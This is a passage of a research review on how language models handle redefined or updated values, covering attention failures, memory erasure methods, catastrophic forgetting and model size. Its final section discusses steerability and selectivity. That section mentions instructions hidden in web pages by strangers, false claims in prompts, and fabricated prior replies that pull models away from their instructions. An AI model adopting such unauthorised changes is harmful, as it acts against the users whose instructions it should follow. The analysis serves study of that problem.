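Guo and colleagues tested whether the current value is still present when a model returns an old one. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the current value from the model's final internal vector. On prompts where the model had answered with an old value, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 85 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, it gave 3 to 6 percent. This suggests the vector still contained the current value, though a probe may detect information that the model doesn't use.

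They also measured m directly in Pythia-160M, taking the strongest old value as the competitor. In one influential attention head, the current value's advantage averaged 1.70 on correct answers and −0.26 on errors, and its share of the attention was 75 percent on correct answers and 40 percent on errors. The content the head would copy from the current value hardly differed between the two. This is good evidence of a selection failure, at least in a very small model.

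Guo and colleagues corrected many errors by changing the attention scores in selected heads. They added a bias to the current value's score and subtracted the same amount from the old values' scores, which raises m by twice the bias. When they adjusted the bias for each prompt, accuracy rose from 28 to 93 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and from 42 to 89 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. A program had to identify the current value beforehand, so this is more a test of the explanation than a practical remedy. In Qwen2.5-14B, a fixed bias corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors.

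Attention weights don't explain every failure. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher for errors than for correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points, statistically compatible with zero. A single m can't describe a whole network either. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one head in Gemma-2-2B-IT helped the right value against its competitor, while removing another hurt it.

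*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence. Gong tested 15 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on the N-back task, in which they must say whether each item matches the one N places earlier. When the models missed a match, the attention heads responsible for the task were usually attending to the right item, but interference from other items then spoiled the decision. In tiny transformers trained for the same study, imprecise attention limited those with one attention layer but not those with two. The formula for m describes a single layer, so it may exaggerate the difficulty for deep models.

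None of these studies measures both overlap and attention under repeated remapping across several sizes of one model family. Gong covers many sizes and reports that larger models spread the task over more attention heads and gain more when the interference is removed, but the N-back task doesn't reassign names. Ravulapalli and Chadha measure overlap only for fixed assignments. Gao and Gao measure the effects of attention heads in four sizes of Qwen3, but with flipped labels.

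In Guo and colleagues' tests on short conversations with a single update, Pythia-160M gave the old value in 129 of 144 trials, and Pythia-1.4B gave it once. Conflicting updates shifted both models' attention towards old values. The larger model may have kept enough of an advantage to answer correctly anyway, but the paper doesn't report how m differed between the two.

### Erasing the old value

If old values cause the competition, a memory could remove them as it stores new ones. The delta rule does this for the linear memory. Before writing a new value v, it reads out the value v̄ that the key currently retrieves, then stores only the difference:

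W_new = W_old + β (v − v̄) kᵀ

The write strength, β, is between 0 and 1. After the write, reading the key gives (1 − β) v̄ + β v. At β = 1, seascape replaces Pollock, no matter how many values were written before it. At β = 0.5, half of the old content remains.

Overlap still matters because writing to one key also changes what any overlapping key retrieves. The change is β (v − v̄) multiplied by the dot product of the two keys. Extra dimensions reduce this side effect, while erasure addresses the separate problem of successive values written to the same key.

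*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) builds the delta rule into linear transformers, which replace softmax attention with a fixed-size memory, and has the network compute β for each write. This memory can exceed its capacity when the text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions. According to *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), the delta rule recalls more than simple addition does with the same memory size. But if a new value completely replaced the first, the first could not be recovered, which is a serious problem for someone who needs the original wording of an amended contract.

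Wang and Sun cite a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg to explain why human recall levels off as outdated items accumulate. In that account, people unbind an old association from working memory before they store the new one. A standard transformer has no equivalent step. An instruction to forget adds tokens to the cache and deletes none, which may be why it helped so little.

### A method modelled on sleep

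*Learning to Forget* proposes a way to suppress outdated entries in softmax attention, called SleepGate. During sleep, the brain is thought to weaken some connections and replay others, and SleepGate imitates this with three components that work on the KV cache:

- A tagger gives each entry a signature for the thing it describes, and marks the entry as outdated when a later one has a similar signature.
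- A forgetting gate, which is a small neural network, gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1.
- A consolidation module merges related entries into a summary.

A "sleep" starts when attention becomes unusually spread out, when too many entries are outdated, or after a set number of tokens. The experiments used a milder version that didn't delete or merge entries. It added 5 ln(r) to each entry's attention score, so an r score of 0.01 lowers the attention score by about 23.

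Xie tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 793,000 parameters, trained from scratch on made-up tokens. SleepGate's components added about 124,000 parameters. Each test prompt gave one entity a series of values and asked for the latest. There were 200 prompts for each length. The table gives percentages.

| Values in the series | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
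| Correct, with SleepGate | 82.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 73.5 | 30.5 | 16.5 |
| Outdated value, with SleepGate | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 23.5 | 55.5 | 62.0 |
| Correct, ordinary full cache | 8.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The comparison with the ordinary cache isn't informative. That model got only 8 percent right when there was only one value to recall, so it had not learned the basic task. The four other methods Xie compared also stayed below 20 percent at every length. SleepGate had extra help in training, including labels for outdated entries and a separate objective for retrieving current values.

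In Xie's theory, a reliable gate should make accuracy independent of the number of updates, but accuracy collapsed between 10 and 30 values. The gate probably failed to identify which entries were outdated, as Xie suggests. The model also had little practice with such long series, because training reached 30 values only at the end. Xie's other suggestion, that 29 suppressed entries may together still outweigh the correct one, is unlikely given the attention formula. Lowering 29 otherwise equal scores by 23 leaves them with less than a hundred-millionth of the total weight, and a score advantage of only 3.4 would keep the latest value's share above half.

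## What continual learning shows about size and forgetting

An outdated value in a prompt stays in the model's cache, but further training can permanently erase an old association. Researchers in continual learning have measured this loss since the 1980s, and some found that larger networks lose less. Their results might help explain why small models fail at remapping, but the comparison is limited because prompting differs from training.

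### Two lists in one network

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on a version of Barnes and Underwood's AB-AC task, in which a second list pairs the same cues with new partners. A teaching simulation of the task on pkg.go.dev gives the network two patterns at once, one for the cue and one for the list. The list pattern has the same role as a phrase such as "in this document", so a network that used it well could keep both answers for each cue.

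The network forgot the first list abruptly, whereas people forgot it gradually as they learned the second. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) gives figures for a companion experiment with sums. The network learned 17 sums that involve adding one, then trained on 17 that involve adding two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100 to 20 percent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 percent after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

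The same weights stored both sets of sums, so a change that improved the network's answers to the new sums could ruin its answers to the old ones. Freezing the weights would have preserved the old answers but prevented any new learning. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity problem. French argued that the damage came largely from overlap between the network's internal patterns for different items. Making the patterns sparser, with fewer active units in each, reduced forgetting but made the network worse at generalising.

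The order of training mattered in animals too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. Returning to 40 seconds took them as long as the change to 8 had, as if they had never learned the original delay. Rats that had learned both delays in mixed sessions could later switch between them quickly. Language models also learn from a mixture, with occasional redefinitions of a word among its ordinary uses. Whether a model retains the rarer pattern may depend on how often it appears and how much of it other training erases between appearances.

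### When larger networks forget less

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits at five successive angles, from upright to a quarter turn. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a network's best accuracy on each earlier angle to its accuracy at the end of training. Increasing the width (the number of units in each layer) from 32 to 2,048 cut this drop from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. Wider networks also learned each new angle slightly better, so learning less doesn't explain why they forgot less. Adding layers didn't reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it.

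The researchers explain the benefit partly through gradients. A task's gradient is the direction in weight space in which its error rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For a small training step on a new task, the effect on an old one is approximately:

change in old error ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the learning rate, and g_old and g_new are the two gradients. The step increases the old error if the gradients point in opposite directions, and has almost no effect on it if they are at right angles. The gradients were closer to right angles in wider networks.

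Mirzadeh and colleagues also prove that capacity can't fully explain forgetting. They construct two linear networks that can represent the same functions, one with a single layer and one with two. On a suitable pair of tasks, the single-layer network forgets nothing but the two-layer network can forget, because gradient descent changes their weights in different ways.

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that size reduced forgetting more in image models that had already trained on about 14 million pictures. Each model learned to classify five kinds of object, then five others. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 percent of its accuracy on the first set, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. The larger models' internal vectors for different classes also overlapped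 less.

This benefit depended on pretraining, since networks that started from random weights forgot roughly the same amount at every size. Pretrained models still forgot less when Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training them on the first set early, so that they started the second with no better accuracy than the networks without pretraining had reached. Most of the experiments used images, although the researchers report similar behaviour in language models.

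Later work narrowed the claim about width. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, derived guarantees about forgetting from the observation that wider networks move less from their starting weights, and found that each increase in width helps less than the last. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports no benefit from width when networks train on each task until they stop improving. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) finds a benefit when training stops early and the network is in the "kernel regime", where it behaves almost like a linear model because its weights barely move.

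*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) attributes the difference to feature learning, which is how much training changes a network's internal features. Greater width seems to protect old knowledge mainly when new training barely changes those features, so a large model that learns a lot from new data may not be protected.

### Which features a small model keeps

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, study a different kind of forgetting. They train models on a fixed mixture of common and rare tasks, rather than on one task after another, and ask whether the models retain a rare task through the long gaps between its examples.

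The theory uses a simple network that must solve many regression tasks, each of which asks it to predict numbers from an input. Every task depends on its own features, which are directions in the input. The network can keep only N of them, where N is its width. Each feature has a utility:

utility = task frequency × feature strength

A feature's strength is how much error ignoring it adds to its task. Multiplying strength by the task's frequency gives the feature's utility, which is its effect on the average error over the whole mixture. The average error is the sum of the utilities of the missing features, so the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. It can therefore leave out a feature that is essential to its own task because that task is rare.

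Suppose common tasks make up 99.75 percent of the training examples and a rare task makes up the other 0.25 percent. The strength of the common tasks' features falls off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the jth common feature has a utility of 0.9975/j². The rare task depends on one feature of strength 1, which has a utility of 0.0025.

- At width 19, the weakest common feature that fits has a utility of 0.9975/361, or about 0.00276. This is more than 0.0025, so the network keeps it and leaves out the rare one.
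- At width 20, the next common feature would have a utility of 0.9975/400, or about 0.00249. The rare feature narrowly beats it and takes the last place.

The network therefore fails the rare task completely at width 19 but can solve it at width 20, although the average error hardly changes. Failure on a rare task can seem to end suddenly at a certain size, even when a model's overall performance improves smoothly as it grows.

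The same calculation gives the minimum width for other frequencies:

| Rare task's share of examples | Width needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.25% | 20 |
| 0.04% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 100 |

In this example, a task that is four times as common needs half the width. A more complicated task needs more width. If the task with a 0.25 percent share also depended on a second feature a quarter as strong as the first, the network would need a width of 41 to keep both features. The exact numbers depend on how quickly the common features weaken, but a developer who wants a small model to learn something rare can try training it on more examples of that thing.

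### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking identifies which features the best network would keep, but not what happens to the others during training. A network that is too narrow still learns something each time it trains on the rare task. Huang and colleagues show that training on the common tasks then erases what it learned.

As the error on the common tasks shrinks, their updates become weaker and disturb the rare feature less. If δ is the remaining error, the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most a constant times √δ. In the worked example, a network that uses all 19 places for common features has a remaining common error of about 0.051, roughly 20 times the rare feature's utility. Doubling the width would roughly halve this error.

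A small network learns a little of the rare task from each example, but updates from common tasks erase it before the next example arrives. To observe this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples in a single batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wider networks kept enough to build on.

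In the main experiment, with 32 tasks, the narrow networks' error stopped falling even when training ran ten times longer. They could learn any one of the tasks, so Huang and colleagues attribute this to competition between tasks rather than a lack of expressive power.

### Rare tasks in real language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, for up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text. Each example consisted of two tokens drawn at random from a set of 100, followed by a one-token answer. In one task the answer depended on a hidden ordering of the 100 tokens, and in the other on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock.

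Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the models trained on only half of them. The other half tested whether a model had learned the rule or just memorised answers. The frequency of task examples in training ranged from about 1,000 in every batch to one in every ten batches.

Larger models learned both tasks from much rarer examples and did better on examples they hadn't seen. On modular addition, only larger models that saw frequent examples learned the rule after first memorising the examples. The model also ended up with a higher error when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, even though the total number was the same.

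The evidence from inside the models is more mixed. For the ordering task, the researchers compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task, using the neurons most involved in it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two were almost exactly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.00008. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. A positive average would help the task, because steps on ordinary text would also reduce its error. The argument for overwriting in the small model therefore depends on this variation, and the similarities alone don't show which updates erased what the model had learned.

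The theory uses both how often a task appears and how complex it is, but of these two variables, the language-model experiments varied only frequency. Huang and colleagues also didn't test models trained for far longer than is efficient for their size, which is how companies now train many small models. The theory predicts that extra training wouldn't save a skill whose utility is too low, but the experiments confirm this only for the simple networks.

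### Studies that find little benefit from size

Evidence from fine-tuning is less favourable to large models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer chemistry questions, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks for general knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. The larger models started with better benchmark scores, but high accuracy on the chemistry questions came with a substantial drop in those scores at every size, and the trade-off looked the same.

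The training method mattered much more than model size. Fine-tuning on written answers caused far more forgetting than reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from how far fine-tuning had moved the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models. In the language models, this measure accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. The comparison of sizes covers only one task and one training method, so size may still help with other tasks or methods.

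Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of abilities in *CapTrack*. They fine-tuned seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical material, then measured changes in reasoning, refusals, tool use, instruction following and many other abilities. They found no consistent relationship between forgetting and model size.

The researchers' detailed results favour larger models slightly more than this summary does. Smaller models clearly lost more of their ability to cite the right source. Small and medium-sized models also accounted for most of the losses in mathematics, in producing a required format and in attempting underspecified requests. The researchers found no size trend for many other abilities, including following instructions, but the trends they did report favoured the larger models.

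Differences between model families were often greater. Training on written instructions and responses reduced Llama's score for following instructions by 13.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for Qwen and 2.9 percent for Gemma. Training on preferences between pairs of answers did much less damage. All seven models used the same training configuration, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

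Other work on language models suggests the opposite of what Ramasesh and colleagues found. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which forgetting became more severe as size increased. This may be only because larger models start with higher scores, which have further to fall.

### Whether large models are only undertrained

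In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) offer a different explanation for why large models appear robust. They trained five Pythia models on 40 million tokens of Korean, then measured forgetting by how much worse each model had become at predicting English and computer code.

| Pythia model | Korean tokens per parameter | Added error on old text, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.247 | 1.448 |
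| 410M | 0.099 | 0.664 |
| 1.4B | 0.028 | 0.473 |
| 6.9B | 0.0058 | 0.109 |
| 12B | 0.0034 | 0.101 |

The smallest model forgot about 14 times as much as the largest, even though the researchers had lowered its learning rate to prevent a worse collapse. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to training tokens per parameter, saying that the largest models are "quiet because they are underfed, not because they are large". They acknowledge, however, that these results can't separate the effect of tokens per parameter from that of size. Every model in the table was trained on the same 40 million tokens, so a model with twice as many parameters had half as many tokens per parameter.

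They therefore trained the two largest models for longer. Between 40 and 160 million tokens, forgetting rose from 0.238 to 0.305 nats in the 6.9B model and from 0.044 to 0.076 in the 12B model. Large models do forget more as training continues, then, but the increase is too small to prove that size is irrelevant. At 160 million tokens, the 6.9B model had read about 0.023 tokens per parameter, close to the 1.4B model's 0.028 in the table, but had forgotten about a third less.

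That comparison is also unfair, because the 6.9B model's learning rate was less than a third as high. Training settings clearly have a large effect on forgetting. After the same 40 million tokens, the 6.9B model had forgotten 0.109 nats in the original run and 0.238 in the longer run, where the learning rate had not yet decayed. Model family matters too. OLMo-2-1B forgot 1.137 nats, more than twice as much as Pythia-1.4B, with about the same number of tokens per parameter.

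Much of the damage was in the model's output vectors, one for each token, which help determine the tokens' logits. Training on Korean kept pushing down the logits of tokens that never appeared in the Korean text, and the usual training algorithm magnified these small, consistent pushes. Slowing the updates to the output vectors removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings tested, generally without harming the new learning.

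These findings are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. The fine-tuning studies test whether an established ability survives later training on something else, while Huang and colleagues examine whether a rare ability becomes established at all. Model size could strongly affect whether a model learns a rare ability even if it has little effect on whether the model keeps an established one.

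### What carries over to a prompt

A model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, so catastrophic forgetting can't directly explain why a small model breaks down partway through. Gradients can't interfere with one another either, because none are computed.

The failure also runs in the opposite direction. McCloskey and Cohen's network was too plastic, so it learned the new partner and lost the old one. A model that answers "hospital" is too stable, because it has kept the old association and failed to use the new one. If larger models resist forgetting better, the analogy taken literally would predict that they hold on to old meanings more firmly. That would fit the results for π redefined as 462, but not those for flipped labels in PaLM.

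The comparison is exact for a linear memory that uses the delta rule. When it stores a new value, the update is a step of gradient descent on the squared error between what the key retrieves and what it should retrieve. The memory therefore trains on its prompt, and it can overwrite an earlier pair as McCloskey and Cohen's network did. Standard transformers keep each entry separately, so this account doesn't apply to them.

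An indirect connection is more plausible. A model has to learn from its training data that a local definition takes priority over a word's usual meaning. If few documents give a familiar word a conflicting meaning and then rely on it, this skill may have low utility. A small model might learn some of it from each example and forget it before the next, while a larger model might accumulate it.

It is unclear how common these documents are. Contracts, mathematics and computer programs often define terms, but many of the terms are new names or familiar words in a slightly narrower sense, so a model can predict most of the text that follows without suppressing a strong association. But one conflicting definition can affect dozens of later predictions in the same document, which would strengthen the skill more than the frequency of these documents suggests.

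Some of the evidence on remapping supports this hypothesis. Symbol tuning gave Flan-PaLM frequent practice with arbitrary labels. Afterwards, the 8B version learned unrelated labels slightly better than an untuned 62B version. Practice with contradictory game rules helped a 7B Qwen model. In both cases, making the skill common in training partly made up for the model's small size, as the utility formula would predict. But fine-tuning may also have taught these models to recognise a particular type of exercise.

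Other results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If small models lacked the skill at all, they should fail on a single explicit definition, yet Gemma-2-2B-Instruct strongly favours "forest". The smallest PaLM model did best on redefined symbols, perhaps by repeating recent text. Wang found more interference in larger base models than in smaller ones, and base models get no extra practice from instruction tuning. The hypothesis could still be true if larger models' stronger old associations outweigh their greater skill, but then it wouldn't be enough to predict which size will do better.

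### Making a model rely on context by erasing what it learned

The balance between stored meaning and context also changes during training. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2025) tracked this balance in BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, using sentences such as "The happy is dog". Here "happy" is in a noun's position but is usually an adjective. As training went on, the model's internal vectors increasingly reflected the word's usual part of speech rather than its position.

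The researchers also replaced words with random vectors, which carry no stored meaning. Early in training, the model could infer the part of speech of these made-up words from the rest of the sentence. By the end, a classifier using the model's internal vectors could identify the part of speech no better than chance. Anand and colleagues saw the same decline in Pythia-1.4B. A model can therefore acquire a general way of using context and then lose it as it memorises more about individual words.

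They studied the cause in a small model with an artificial vocabulary of 10,000 words. When a few words were very common and most were rare, the model relied on memory for the common ones and on context for the rare ones. It learned to use context only if some words could be either a noun or an adjective, which bears directly on redefinition. In the main experiments 10 percent of words were ambiguous, so memory alone could reach 95 percent accuracy. Using context could add only the last 5 points, and would have added nothing if no words were ambiguous.

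This is a small-scale version of the problem that redefinitions pose in ordinary text. If "doctor" nearly always means a physician, a model can do very well without checking whether the document redefines the word.

Anand and colleagues then made stored meanings unreliable on purpose by replacing all the word vectors with random ones every 1,000 training steps, a method called active forgetting. Because the vectors no longer held reliable information, the rest of the network learned to use context, even for words it had never seen. But the model also lost the ability to store information about words in their vectors, which would be a serious defect in a language model.

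A milder method, temporary forgetting, stops the resets after a set number of steps and then lets the vectors train normally. The resulting model used memory for common words and context for rare or unseen ones. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 large on ordinary text, replacing about 10 percent of the tokens with random vectors and restoring the original vectors after every update. This had a similar benefit, making the model much better at completing simple logical arguments that contained an unknown term.

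Neither method does quite what a glossary requires. With temporary forgetting, the model still relies on memory for common words such as "doctor". With active forgetting, it follows context for common words too, but loses their stored meanings, which users still need wherever the glossary doesn't apply. The study didn't compare model sizes, so it shows that training can change how much a model of a fixed size relies on context rather than memory, but not whether small models need this help more.

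### An experiment with injected definitions

Huang and colleagues' method could test the hypothesis if the inserted examples were redefinitions instead of invented sums and orderings. The experiment might work like this:

1. Train several sizes of model on the same text, with short documents added that redefine a common word and then use it in the new sense.
2. Vary how often these documents appear, and keep some words and meanings out of them for testing.
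3. Train a matching set of models on documents that define meaningless words, so that they learn to use definitions without practising conflict.
4. Throughout training, measure the margin between the new and old answers on the reserved words, and check that the usual meanings still hold in prompts without a definition.

If the hypothesis is right, small models should need more frequent redefinitions than large ones before they can override a reserved word's usual meaning. Delivering the same number of documents in widely spaced bursts should hurt small models most, and their margins should rise after each burst and then fall back. Under the worked example's assumptions, a model half as wide would need about four times as many redefinitions, though real text may follow a different curve.

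If small models instead failed no matter how often they saw redefinitions, they would probably lack the capacity to apply them. If practice with meaningless words helped just as much, the rare skill would be using definitions in general rather than suppressing a familiar meaning. If small models handled single redefinitions well but still failed after dozens of updates in one prompt, the cause would more likely be overlap or poor selection while reading the prompt.

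The main difficulty is that ordinary text already contains an unknown number of redefinitions. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing tasks that were unlikely to occur naturally. An experimenter could similarly introduce every redefinition with a made-up symbol that almost never appears in ordinary text. The models might then learn to apply redefinitions only when that symbol appears, so the final test should also include an ordinary glossary.

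## Whether larger models are easier to steer through context

Adapting to an unusual instruction is only good when the person giving it has the right to do so. The evidence on remapping could be summarized as showing that small models break down when given such instructions while large ones adapt, but that summary leaves out who gave the instructions. A model that accepts a contract's definition of "Trademarks" shouldn't also accept one that a stranger has hidden in a web page.

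### Steerability and selectivity

When something pushes a model to change its behaviour, the model can follow a change that the user wants, follow one that the user doesn't want, or become incoherent. Steerability through context is the rate at which it adopts authorised changes, meaning those that come from someone whose instructions it is supposed to follow. Selectivity also takes account of the unwanted ones:

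selectivity = rate of adopting authorised changes − rate of adopting unauthorised changes

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Model | Authorised changes adopted | Unauthorised changes adopted | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Large A | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Large B | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Large C | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

All three large models are twice as steerable as the small one, but selectivity rises in A, stays the same in B and falls in C. Testing only authorised changes wouldn't reveal this difference. Experimenters should also report how often a model becomes incoherent, because selectivity is zero both for a model that answers everything with gibberish and for one that accepts every change.

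### Steering a model towards a value

The best evidence that larger models are more steerable comes from a test of moral judgement. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2025) collects 345 high-stakes dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as safety and self-esteem. Each prompt describes a character who sees both sides but prioritises one value. The model must predict whether this character would find a proposed action acceptable.

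The researchers measure the model's preference with and without the character description, on a scale from 0 (always safety) to 1 (always self-esteem). Steerability towards a value is how far the description moves the model towards that value, as a share of the distance it could have moved. If a model starts at 0.6 and a character who prioritises safety moves it to 0.15, it has moved 0.45 out of a possible 0.6, or 75 percent.

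Lee and colleagues compared pairs of models from five families and found that the larger ones had significantly higher steerability, summed over both directions. The smaller ones moved less evenly, going further towards one value than towards its rival. Models with a strong initial preference were also harder to move the other way, as with strong priors in remapping, though the correlation was weak (−0.24) and significant within only two of the families.

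All of the character descriptions are legitimate, so this test measures steerability but not selectivity. It also partly tests reading comprehension, since a small model may fail to adapt because it has misunderstood the character.

### False claims and stray words

Text can also influence a model when nobody intends it to. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) introduced the term "contextual entrainment" for language models' tendency to make a token more probable just because it appeared in the prompt. This sometimes helps. Llama-3.1-8B's top completions for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but a preceding sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia shifted them towards "Spanish".

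Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how entrainment changes with size. They used seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion. Each prompt put a short text before a factual question, such as one about the capital of Germany. Entrainment, E, is the amount by which this text raises the logit of a wrong answer that it contains. For each kind of text, the researchers fitted a power law in the number of parameters, N:

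E = a × N^b

| Text before the question | Example | b in Cerebras-GPT | b in Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −0.330 | −0.258 |
| Related fact | The capital of France is Paris. | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Unrelated fact | Dolphins are mammals. | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random word | Telescope. | +0.217 | +0.156 |

Doubling a model's size multiplies entrainment by 2^b, so entrainment shrinks with size when b is negative and grows when b is positive. In Cerebras-GPT, each doubling reduces the boost from a false claim by about 20 percent and increases the boost from a random word by about 16 percent. Between the smallest and largest of these models, the boost from a false claim fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

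Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at reproducing patterns from the prompt and at filtering out content that conflicts with what they have learned. A false claim about Germany conflicts with stored knowledge, so filtering outweighs copying. The word "Telescope" is not a claim, so the model copies it without filtering it out. This explanation resembles the theory of Shi and colleagues, in which larger networks pick up more noise from their examples.

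This is plausible, but Kukreja and colleagues measured only the models' outputs. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines the attention heads behind entrainment and proposes a mixed circuit rather than a separate set of heads for each kind of fact. How such a circuit changes with model size is still unknown.

The paper also describes larger models as relatively worse at ignoring arbitrary words. In Cerebras-GPT, these words had more influence on larger models but were less likely to change their answers. A random word reduced the right answer's average margin over the wrong one by 2.18 nats in the largest model, compared with 0.73 in the smallest. But the largest model started with a much bigger margin, so it still had a bigger one after the random word (8.24 nats, compared with 5.54).

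False claims did much more to weaken the models' preference for the right answer. After a false claim, the right answer trailed on average in the six smaller Cerebras-GPT models, by 5.53 nats in the smallest, and led only in the 13B model, by 1.03 nats. In Pythia, it led at every size, by 0.90 nats in the smallest model and 4.14 in the largest.

Whether this resistance is an improvement depends on what the user wants. "The capital of Germany is Munich" could be misinformation or the premise of a novel, and it has much the same form as a glossary entry. The prompts don't indicate which is intended. A larger model may resist the statement because it has become more selective, or just because its prior is stronger, in which case it would also resist the statement when a novelist intended it as a premise.

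### An instruction against a repeated pattern

Selectivity is easier to examine when a prompt contains both an explicit instruction and something that contradicts it. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to answer every question in a certain way, such as with the word "USA". They then added 1 to 50 replies to the conversation that broke the instruction, for example by saying "EU", and presented them as the model's own. Finally, they asked a new question and checked whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern in the replies.

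In five of the main tests, the reply was always the same word or sentence. In the other eight, it varied with the question. For example, one instruction asked for Russian translations, while the earlier replies were in French. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths. The switch point is the smallest number of contrary replies tested at which the model followed the instruction 50 percent of the time or less.

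| Model | Fixed replies: followed instruction | Fixed replies: switch point | Varied replies: followed instruction | Varied replies: switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
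| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Every model, in at least some of the tests, followed its instructions much less often as contrary replies accumulated. But size doesn't explain how the models ranked. With fixed replies, the three models with 70 billion parameters followed the instruction 99, 89 and 2 percent of the time, and the larger Gemma and Qwen models each did worse than the smaller model in the same family. With varied replies, the larger Gemma did slightly better than the smaller one, and the larger Qwen again did worse.

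Scores on capability tests were not much more informative. Camassa and Shiller compared their results with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFBench, a test of instruction following. Neither predicted behaviour with fixed replies (all p-values above 0.28). With varied replies, the correlation was 0.35 for GPQA and 0.55 for IFBench, and the IFBench correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). A sample of 13 models is too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

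Training and reasoning had clearer effects. OLMo 3.1 32B followed the instruction with varied replies 4 percent of the time after training on written answers, and 22 percent after further training on preferences between answers. When Hermes-4 70B was allowed to reason before answering, its rate with fixed replies rose from 2 to 68 percent. But in one case, Hermes reasoned that every answer should be "USA" and then answered "EU".

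If only the instruction counts as authorised, a model's selectivity is the rate at which it follows the instruction minus the rate at which it follows the pattern. With fixed replies, selectivity is 98 points for Llama 3.3 and −98 for Qwen3 235B. Context strongly influences both models, but Llama 3.3 almost always follows the instruction, while Qwen3 235B almost always follows the pattern.

Following the pattern may not always be a mistake, since the user never objected to the earlier replies. When Hermes had to translate a question into Russian after 43 French translations, it reasoned that the user might have meant French all along. A person might conclude the same, though few would after a single wrong reply.

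Compliance also depended on the content of the instruction. With fixed replies, Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions 87 percent of the time when they agreed with its trained values or the facts, such as "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", and 6 percent of the time when they contradicted them. An experimenter's choice of instructions could therefore make Opus look highly selective or hardly selective at all.

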